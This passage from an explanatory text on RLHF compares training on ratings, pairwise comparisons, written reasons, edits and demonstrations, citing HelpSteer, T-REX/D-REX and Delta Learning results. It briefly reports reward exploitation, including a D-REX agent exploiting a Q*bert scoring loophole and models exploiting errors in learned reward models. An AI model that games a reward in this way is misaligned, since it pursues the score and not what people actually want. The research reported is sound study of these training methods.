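A strength rating still describes a pair. If B beats C, B may be a good reply or merely the less bad one, and the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only score differences, cannot tell these cases apart. A score for a single reply has a fixed meaning. The annotators for HelpSteer2, the dataset that HelpSteer2-Preference extends, rated every reply on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A regression reward model learns to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error,

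L = (predicted rating − annotator's rating)².

Because the same prompts and replies had both ratings and comparisons, Wang and colleagues could compare the two kinds of training directly.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength (scaled loss) | 92.7 |
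| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well once the loss for comparisons included preference strength. The four additional attributes did not improve the overall score, possibly because the five goals sometimes conflict. The attributes do show whether a reply lost points for an error or for being too long.

Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave the best result, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on which one they preferred in 45.5% of cases. However, the gain was only 0.7 points, on a benchmark that Wang and colleagues stopped using in their next project. By then, the best reward models scored above 95 on it, and some of its correct answers could be identified by their formatting.

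That next project, HelpSteer3-Preference, was more than four times as large and added specialist annotators for science, code and 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues used the scaled loss throughout. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of length and formatting, their best ordinary reward model scored 82.4 after training on only the multilingual fifth of the data. The same model scored 77.3 when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. Training on all of HelpSteer3-Preference gave 78.5, so the additional comparisons did not produce a better reward model on this test.

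The closest comparison of scores and pairs under equal conditions used paintings rather than dialogue. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category of painting. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities and, after a two-day break, compared the same paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the whole panel's ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores.

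Experts agreed less on scores than on comparisons, partly because they used the scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, although every expert had reference paintings showing what each score meant for the category being judged. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which painting is better. But comparisons alone gave no common scale. When the researchers converted them to scores by two methods, the results differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Fixing a few paintings at scores on which the experts had closely agreed reduced the difference to 0.16.

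Comparisons also took much longer, about 108 expert-hours against 7 for scores. A ranking from three experts' scores correlated 0.910 with the full scoring panel's ranking, and a ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated 0.860 with the full comparison panel's. The three sets of scores took only about a fifth as long as the one set of comparisons. These times may not carry over to dialogue, because reading two long replies takes longer than looking at two paintings.

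Absolute scores are most useful for deciding whether a reply is good enough, for instance when selecting demonstrations. Developers can use a regression reward model to reject every reply with a predicted score below 3, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can only identify the best of the available replies, even if all of them are bad.

### Written reasons

Asking annotators for a reason can help check that they are paying attention, and developers can also train on what they write. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference justified each choice in writing. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss to train a model to read two replies, write a justification and then give a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0.

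Most of the loss came from maths and code, where the score fell from 90.9 to 84.9. On difficult general conversations, the category closest to the annotators' own task, the reasons raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2. Using justifications from up to three people per comparison, instead of one, raised the overall score by 2 points. Human reasons may therefore help on the kind of prompt people wrote them for, but both verdict-giving models did worse than reward models that only output a score.

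Reward models that write reasons have done better than ordinary ones. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a critique before it gives a score. It reached 84.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4 for the best ordinary reward model, and averaging 32 critiques raised this to 85.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the critique-writing model started from a different language model, one already trained to reason. The critique-writing model also needs more than 100 times as much computing per judgement, which makes it impractical for scoring the many replies that RLHF generates.

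### Edited replies

An annotator who corrects a reply produces both a demonstration and a comparison, since the corrected version should be better than the original. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta had annotators improve some of the chosen replies, which produced three-way rankings with the edited reply first, the chosen reply second and the rejected reply last.

An edit can also isolate a fault. Replies A and D differ in length, layout and advice, so a reward model cannot learn from A's ranking above D which difference mattered. If an annotator changes "boiling" to "lukewarm" in D and nothing else, the original and edited replies form a new pair that differs only in the step that would have killed the yeast.

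For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both reasons and edits. Three to five annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on each reply, and a separate group edited 14,461 of the replies to follow that feedback. The team left out replies that most annotators found perfect, which need no editing, or useless, which need rewriting from scratch. At first, some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they wanted. These edits tended to shorten the reply, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it.

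The team used SFT to train one model to write feedback and another to edit replies accordingly. The editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies everything predicts most tokens correctly and has a low SFT loss. To fix this, the team used comparisons to train a reward model to prefer good edits over both unchanged replies and edits that ignored the feedback. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

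Adding feedback and editing raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 74.8, but raised a stronger model's score only from 85.0 to 87.0. To test whether the feedback mattered, the team also trained an editing model without it. On Arena Hard, this model scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for the matching model with feedback and 85.0 for no editing. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without feedback did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. Feedback therefore seems to help an editor mainly on hard prompts, though the Arena Hard differences are close to the margin of error.

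All these scores come from AI judges. In the one human test, annotators compared two replies to each of 44 prompts: the stronger model's original reply and one from an enlarged version of the system. They preferred the new reply on 16 prompts, the original on 7, and saw no clear difference on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

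The edited replies can also serve as demonstrations for another model. Wang and colleagues had the enlarged system answer about 22,000 prompts and trained Llama-3.3-70B on the answers with SFT, which raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8. Human edits account for only part of this gain, because the demonstrations began as replies from the stronger model, and the system produced several versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest. A comparison using roughly equal computing shows the effect of editing more clearly. Picking the best of 16 unedited replies scored 88.5, while picking the best of eight edited ones scored 91.0.

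## Why might a ranking teach more than a demonstration?

In raw bits, a demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If each token of a written reply carries 1 bit, a 200-token reply carries about 200 bits, while a comparison carries at most 1. In robotics, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) call a comparison much less informative than a demonstration for the same reason in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows a person's action at every step, but a comparison shows only which whole attempt the person preferred.

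Most of the 200 bits have nothing to do with quality, however. The writer of bread reply A could have put "leave it for another hour" instead of "wait another hour", and the advice would be just as good. What matters is how much the annotator's answer reveals about the score r. Bıyık and colleagues calculate this as a difference:

information about r = H(answer) − H(answer | r).

H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what the annotator will write or choose when their values are unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when their values are known exactly. For a demonstration the second term is large, because there are many equally good ways to write the same advice. If the first term were 200 bits and the second 190, the demonstration would provide only 10 bits about what makes a reply good. The same correction applies to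 comparisons. If two replies are identical, the annotator's choice between them is a coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy but provides no information about quality.

A demonstration that provides ten bits of information still provides more than a comparison that provides one. An annotator can probably make several comparisons in the time it takes to write a 200-token demonstration, but that alone does not show that rankings teach more.

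### Choosing from two replies or from all of them

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of feedback with one formula. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and higher-scoring options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. In a comparison, C contains two replies, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every reply the person could have written. A demonstration is therefore like the first step of a Plackett–Luce ranking over an enormous list, of which the learner sees only the winner.

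SFT also fits this description. If the score r of a reply is log π(y | x), then exp(r) is the reply's probability, and the probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π(y | x), the probability that SFT increases.

On this view, one demonstration can teach more than one comparison. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. Its reward function has unknown weights for avoiding the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching a goal. If a person sees two paths to the goal and picks the one that goes round the rug, this rules out the half of all reward functions that favour going on the rug. It provides no information about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates a path round the rug to the goal, this also rules out reward functions that penalise reaching the goal or favour dirtying the rug,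 because the person could have chosen a path that missed the goal or grazed the rug.

The size of this advantage depends on how carefully the person chooses. By the earlier toss-up calculation, even a choice from an enormous set of equally good replies provides less than 1 unit of information, compared with 0.5 for a comparison. A demonstration from someone choosing almost at random therefore provides about as much information as two comparisons. It provides much more if the person has picked the best of everything that could be written, but no annotator can consider all those replies. An annotator who has never heard of adding fresh yeast to dough will leave that advice out without having rejected it. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may assume the wrong set of options because it cannot observe them. In a comparison, the learner can observe both replies the annotator had to choose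 from.

### What a demonstration leaves open

Rankings include bad replies as well as good ones, so they also show the learner what to avoid. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a learned reward can fit an expert's behaviour perfectly and still miss large differences between the alternatives. In their example, an expert always takes the first of three possible actions, and one of the other two is far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others explains everything the expert does, but treats the other two as equal. A ranking of all three actions rules out this reward.

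For the bread question, the demonstration is consistent with a score of 1 for reply A and 0 for every other reply, even though B helps and D ruins the dough. Scoring B and D equally does no harm as long as the model can produce A. It matters when the model can't, for example when it doesn't know the full answer and has to choose between a short, incomplete reply and a confident, wrong one.

Brown and colleagues also point out the extreme case of a reward that is zero for every option. This reward fits any set of demonstrations, because it makes the expert's choice as good as any other. A strict ranking excludes it, because A cannot score higher than B if both score zero.

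The all-zero problem affects only learners that assume just that the expert chose a best option. Under the formula of Jeon and colleagues, an all-zero reward would make reply A no more likely than a random string of tokens, so a single sensible demonstration is strong evidence against that reward. SFT also avoids the problem, because it doesn't infer a reward. The remaining argument is that a demonstration doesn't put the unchosen replies in order.

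Brown and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and measure its ambiguity as the volume of all the weights consistent with the data. They prove that a full ranking of every possible way of behaving never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best one. This is close to true by definition, since the full ranking includes which one is best. This result doesn't show that ranking four replies is more informative than writing one.

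The other, more practical result is that each random, error-free comparison halves the remaining volume on average, so seven comparisons are enough to remove 99% of it. This restates the 1-bit limit, and it is less impressive than it sounds because, with 1,000 features, cutting the volume by 99% could mean narrowing the range of each weight by less than half a percent.

### Judging is easier than writing

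*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. Someone who has never baked could not write reply A, but can probably see that it is more useful than reply C.

They name tasks with very few possible outcomes as an exception. Judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a question is as hard as answering it. The advantage returns if the answer must include an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. Reply D suggests another exception, which is when the annotator can't recognise the faults. It gives a reason for using boiling water ("to wake the yeast"), and a person who doesn't know that boiling water kills yeast might find this convincing.

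The Llama 2 researchers made a related argument about consistency. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns the whole range, including the worst examples. The skill of the best writers also limits what the model can learn. People probably agree more when they compare two replies, and a reward model can learn to give low scores to the worst replies.

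What people do can also differ from what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. In their own study, 15 people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second system produced the better robot. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and some robots trained only on demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal. But participants did not find the system with comparisons significantly easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. Typing a reply is much easier than steering a robot arm, so the advantage of comparisons may be smaller for dialogue.

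### Scores can be easier to learn than behaviour

Judging may also be easier to learn than writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways to train a dialogue model on human comparisons. Developers can train the model on them directly with DPO, or first train a reward model and use it to label new replies. The second method cannot add information about human preferences, because the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons. The paper proves that if the dialogue model and the reward model can represent the same scores, the two methods lead to the same result under ideal conditions.

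In practice, the longer route worked better. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both routes. For the longer route, the dialogue model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the team ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than that of DPO on the original comparisons, and the gap stayed about the same with less data.

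Swamy and colleagues attribute the result to a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary may require a simpler rule than writing one, and the simpler rule can be learned from fewer examples. The learner then needs to search only among the behaviours that score well under that rule. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the dialogue model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the dialogue model.

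They also tested two tasks in which verification should have little or no advantage. One was writing two-word summaries, which is not much more complicated than recognising good ones, and the longer route gained about 1 point at most. The other task used ROUGE-L as its score, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model would need the reference summary to calculate that score, and a model that had the summary could simply copy it. The longer route gave no improvement on this task.

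These experiments test two ways of using comparisons, so they don't show whether comparisons teach more than demonstrations. They do suggest that learning a score is worthwhile when good replies are long and complicated but recognisable by fairly simple signs.

### Going beyond the demonstrator

An imitator usually does about as well as the average of its sources. It can do slightly better if their mistakes are random, because the mistakes partly cancel out. A learner with a score can instead look for behaviour that scores higher than anything in its data. Two methods from robotics and video games show that this can work.

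*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model to mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best, then trains on that reward with reinforcement learning. On two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the trained behaviour was significantly better than the demonstrations.

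The experiment also shows how imitation wastes mediocre examples. One imitation method used for comparison trained on only the best demonstration, and another trained on all of them, good and bad. T-REX could use the worse demonstrations without copying them, because the ranking showed which ones were worse. In the bread example, imitation must either discard B or teach the model to write B, whereas a ranking can use B to show that A is better and D is worse.

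Brown and colleagues then developed D-REX, which needs no human ranking. It trains an imitator on the demonstrations, then makes it take random actions with increasing frequency. More random actions generally make the behaviour worse, so D-REX ranks the behaviour by the amount of randomness and uses that ranking as T-REX does. The table shows the scores on five of the nine tasks, with the best of three training runs for both learning methods.

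| Task | Best demonstration | Imitation | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks without any human rankings. The improvement therefore came from the assumption that randomness makes behaviour worse and from a search for higher scores, rather than from extra human information. Human rankings may add information, but a system can surpass its demonstrator without them.

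The paper also gives a condition that guarantees success:

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ).

J is the total true reward. The left side measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained behaviour differs from the best behaviour, and ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any single step. The factor γ, below 1, determines how much later steps count. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right side.

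Weak demonstrators are easier to surpass than strong ones. The demonstrations for D-REX came from partly trained programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. Replies by skilled annotators leave less, so the reward model has to be more accurate to improve on them.

In Pong, the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points, but D-REX scored −10 after optimizing a reward it had learned badly. Imitation limits how much better than its source a model can become, but it also offers some protection against becoming much worse.

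### Correcting the model's own mistakes

A person writing a demonstration does not see what the model would have written. If a model tends to give confident but harmful advice, a hundred demonstrations like A may never include the mistake in D. An annotator who ranks the model's own replies can put D last, which directly discourages a mistake the model makes.

The benefit of a ranking depends on the annotator's judgement, not just on having the model's replies in the data. One could treat every demonstration as the chosen reply and the model's own reply to the same prompt as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a simple linear loss, this produces on average exactly the same update as SFT. The model's replies occur in proportion to their current probabilities, so pushing all of them down equally has no net effect. Correcting a mistake requires information about which replies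 are worse than the others.

Labelling replies with a reward model is a weaker form of this correction because it adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used to generate replies for the reward model to label, but the win rate barely changed. Fresh human comparisons can reveal faults that the reward model has missed, including habits the dialogue model has picked up since the original comparisons.

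### What a ranking cannot supply

If all four replies to the bread question were like C, an annotator could only pick the least useless one, because a ranking cannot add a good reply that nobody proposed. Song and colleagues also found in their experiments that better replies mattered more than the ranking method.

Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, used 15 minutes of human comparisons to train a program to land a simulated spacecraft. Only one of three runs succeeded. In the other two, the program learned only to hover, because it never produced behaviour that would have allowed a person to give useful comparisons.

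Their own method let a person assemble landings from simpler skills, such as "stabilise" and "fly left", which took about an hour to define. At each step, the person watched what each skill would do next and picked the best. Assembling eight landings again took about 15 minutes, and a program trained on them landed successfully more than 90% of the time in all three runs. Each pick was both a demonstration and a comparison with the rejected options. In early experiments, programs that imitated only the chosen options often did much worse than the demonstrations, so the team trained on the comparisons. The person still had to provide good behaviour, but the rejected options helped the program learn from it.

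A similar problem occurs in language models that learn from rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that with one reward based on the probability of a reference answer, a model that almost never reaches that answer learns nothing. SFT avoids this problem because it increases log p rather than p, where p is the probability of a good reply. If p is a logistic function of a parameter that training adjusts, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p for log p and to p(1 − p) for p. At p = 0.001, the SFT gradient is a thousand times as large, so a demonstration can teach a reply that the model would almost never have produced on its own.

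A learned score also has errors that a model can exploit, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. The search that takes a model beyond its demonstrators also leads it to these errors. The huge Q\*bert score in the table has a related cause. The agent trained with D-REX found a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Those points count as success in the game's score, but a person who wanted to see the game played well might not count them.

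### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using both kinds of feedback. Palan and colleagues used demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward function and then comparisons to refine it. Bıyık and colleagues, who extended that work, express the rough idea as a probability for each possible reward function:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) · exp(β × total score of the demonstrations under r).

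Each later comparison multiplies this by the probability of the person's answer under r. They set β for demonstrations to just 0.02 in most of their experiments, so that an imperfect demonstration would not outweigh the comparisons.

The paper argues that collecting demonstrations before comparisons provides at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, because the robot has no influence on its content. But the robot chooses which comparisons to ask for, and it can choose better ones after seeing a demonstration. It looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. The argument assumes that people demonstrate according to the exponential formula above. It is also strongest for a single question, because the robot picks each question as if it were the last, which the paper acknowledges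 does not guarantee the best series.

Simulations on four robot and driving tasks supported starting with demonstrations and then moving to comparisons, though the advantage of this order was small. Having a demonstration at all helped much more. In three of the tasks, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. But on a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to produce, starting with three was worse than starting with one. When Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm choose the more informative kind of feedback at each point, it also chose demonstrations early and comparisons later.

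Developers of dialogue models usually also run SFT before preference training, but the proof does not directly apply to their work. They often do not choose comparisons to resolve a particular uncertainty, and SFT produces a model that writes replies, not a set of probabilities for reward functions. The landing experiment gives a more practical reason to start with demonstrations: annotators can give useful comparisons only once the model produces some replies worth choosing.

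## What do experiments comparing rankings with demonstrations show?

In 2021, Askell and colleagues ran the first large comparison of the two kinds of training. They used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and nine tasks, each with pairs of texts, one good and one bad. They trained some models to imitate the good texts, using the SFT loss, and others to score both texts, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

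### Picking the better reply

The nine tests measured how well a model could recognize a good text rather than write one. A reward model picks the text with the highest score. An imitating model has no scores, so the team compared texts by the average log-probability per token that the model gave them. Without the averaging, a long text would nearly always lose to a short one, because every extra token lowers the total.

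| Task | Kind | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Ranked | Picking the summary that annotators preferred | Reward model far better |
| HellaSwag | Ranked | Picking the most sensible continuation of an event | Reward model far better |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | Picking the more pleasant of two scenarios | Reward model better |
| Code | Right or wrong | The top-ranked program passes its tests | About equal |
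| Lambada | Right or wrong | The top-ranked guess is the missing last word | About equal |
| Four other ethics tasks | Right or wrong | Judging whether, for example, an action is acceptable | About equal |

For the code task, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions, deleted the body of each one and had models rewrite it. The team then ran the functions' own tests to see which versions were correct. Next, it generated 100 versions of each new function and measured how often the top-ranked version was correct. In some cases the top-ranked version became less likely to be correct as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model overrates.

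Askell and colleagues attribute the split to the quality of the "good" text in each pair. A program that passes its tests is a sound example to imitate, but a summary that beats one other summary may still be mediocre, which makes it a poor example for a model to imitate.

The tests favoured the reward models, which had been trained to make exactly this kind of choice. That can't explain the whole pattern, because they had the same advantage on the right-or-wrong tasks and gained almost nothing from it. A more serious problem is that the imitation models were unusually strong on two of the right-or-wrong tasks. The code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, and guessing a missing last word is close to what pretraining teaches. There were also only three ranked tasks, and the line between ranked and right-or-wrong tasks is blurred, because a program either passes its tests or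 doesn't, but some correct programs are much better than others.

The later *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small language model. It reports that preference training helped most on tasks where one can tell better answers from worse ones but can't list the right ones, and its main example is open-ended writing. It gives no figures for this comparison.

### Rankings on top of demonstrations

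In InstructGPT's test of writing, annotators preferred the replies of RLHF models to those of SFT models of the same size. They also preferred the largest RLHF model to GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. The figure fell to about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

These win rates show that rankings can add something to demonstrations. They don't show that a model learns more from a ranking than from a demonstration, because the RLHF models started as SFT models and so learned from both. The RLHF models also required more human work, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test how much the SFT model would have improved if the same extra effort had gone into more demonstrations. The earlier work on summaries has the same limitation.

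### Learning from two weak replies

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by using the same replies for both methods. They trained models with SFT on the chosen replies and with DPO on the pairs, and deliberately used chosen replies that were no better than those the model could already write. They proposed that the gap in quality between the two replies (the "delta") can be enough to improve a model even when both are poor.

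The labels in this experiment and the later ones below came from automated sources rather than human annotators: AI judges, reward models, answer checks, simple counts, or a rule that treated the larger model's reply as better. The results therefore show what a model can learn from the form of a comparison, not how well people make comparisons.

The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as its measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 5.9 headings per reply before training.

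| Training | Headings in the chosen reply | Headings in the rejected reply | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate replies with three headings lowered the number of headings, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO taught the model to add headings but not when to stop. A reader would find the result useless, though it would be a great success if more headings meant higher quality.

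The next experiment used real differences in quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons between replies from many models, and removed every reply from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. This left only pairs in which even the chosen reply was weak. They then trained two Llama models and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen replies | DPO on the pairs |
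|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered performance much more than DPO raised it. The larger model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, so the comparison mainly shows that weak replies are bad demonstrations but can still be useful in preference pairs.

In a variant, the chosen replies came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, and the rejected ones from a 3B model in the same family. The model could not have learned anything from its own replies alone, and SFT on them lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, so the improvement depended on which reply the model learned to prefer and not just on running DPO.

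### Replacing strong replies with weak pairs

The largest gains came from a realistic training recipe. The Tülu 3 preference data contained replies to 271,000 prompts, many of them written by models with around 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o had picked the better replies at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen reply and an even smaller one write every rejected reply. They ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had so far learned only from demonstrations, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

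| Comparisons used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen replies | Average of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | Several models | 63.0 |

The small models' replies worked as well as the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen replies 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the original ones. The same Qwen pair matched the original comparisons for another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, with a score of 55.0 against 54.8.

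"Weak" is an imprecise label for the 3B Qwen model, which had about the same average score as Tülu but scored twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2). Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore be ordinary learning from a better source. The results on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows exact instructions, are stronger evidence. Qwen scored 64.0 and Tülu 71.3, yet learning to prefer Qwen's replies raised Tülu to 78.6. More than a third of the total improvement came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares replies to everyday requests. Tülu's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

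To find out how large the gap has to be, the team paired seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o rated 10,000 replies from each model on a five-point scale. Tülu's average rose with the gap between the two ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairs whose chosen reply came from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model was so much worse than Tülu.

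Two combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made Tülu worse. Training on these pairs lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected replies, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suggest that the damage was serious here because both replies were much better than Tülu's own, so the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

SFT behaved more predictably, helping only when the replies came from a model stronger than Tülu, and helping more the stronger that model was. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's replies gave a smaller gain than DPO with chosen replies from the 3B model. This comparison may be unfair to SFT, because Tülu had already undergone extensive SFT on replies from people and GPT-4o.

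### Two bad teachers and a better student

Geng and colleagues also proved that this can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of learner. Here a model gives yes-or-no answers to random inputs. One can picture the model and the correct rule as two arrows. The model's accuracy depends only on the angle between them, falling from 100% at 0° to 80% at 36° and 50% at 90°.

A student model with 80% accuracy is trained to prefer the answers of a teacher with 70% accuracy to those of a teacher with 60%. When the teachers agree, their answers cancel and the student learns nothing. On average, each training step moves the student's weight vector in the direction of the better teacher's weight vector minus the worse teacher's.

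If the three make unrelated mistakes, each arrow has one part that points towards the truth and another that points in its own direction.

| Arrow | Truth | Student's mistakes | Better teacher's mistakes | Worse teacher's mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Better teacher | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 70% |
| Worse teacher | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 60% |
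| Better minus worse | 0.28 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.95 | – |
| Student + 0.08 × difference | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 80.2% |
| Student + 0.5 × difference | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.40 | −0.48 | 76.6% |

The difference between the teachers is a weak signal of what is correct, so a little training improves the student. The difference also contains both teachers' mistakes, and with too much training these outweigh the benefit.

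The proof gives the condition for improvement as

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 × overlap > 0,

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the "truth" values of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own mistakes. It is zero in the table, which leaves 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.10. Random arrows with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student.

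The proof doesn't show that imitation would fail. In the same example, a student that imitated only the better teacher would reach almost 82% accuracy before falling towards 70%. Comparisons have a clear advantage when both teachers are wrong more often than right. Imitating a teacher with 45% accuracy makes the student worse from the first step, but comparing that teacher with one at 40% still moves the student towards correct answers. The assumption that mistakes are random is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar texts and may share many errors.

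### The case for better chosen replies

Pan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in the same year, using the same starting model. They found that the quality of the chosen reply matters most and that the rejected reply matters much less. They had a reward model sort five replies to each prompt from best to worst, then ran DPO on different combinations of these replies. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for prompts from two public datasets.

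| Chosen reply / rejected reply | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen reply from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected reply from high to worst quality added only 2.9. A better chosen reply also widens the quality gap between the two replies, so these results can't separate the effect of the chosen reply's quality from the effect of the gap.

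A second experiment separately varied the quality of the chosen replies and the gap between chosen and rejected replies. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen replies raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0. With the chosen replies held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the score by 1.4, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another set raised it by 0.8. The effects were smaller on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the better chosen replies at the wider gap raised the score by only 0.7.

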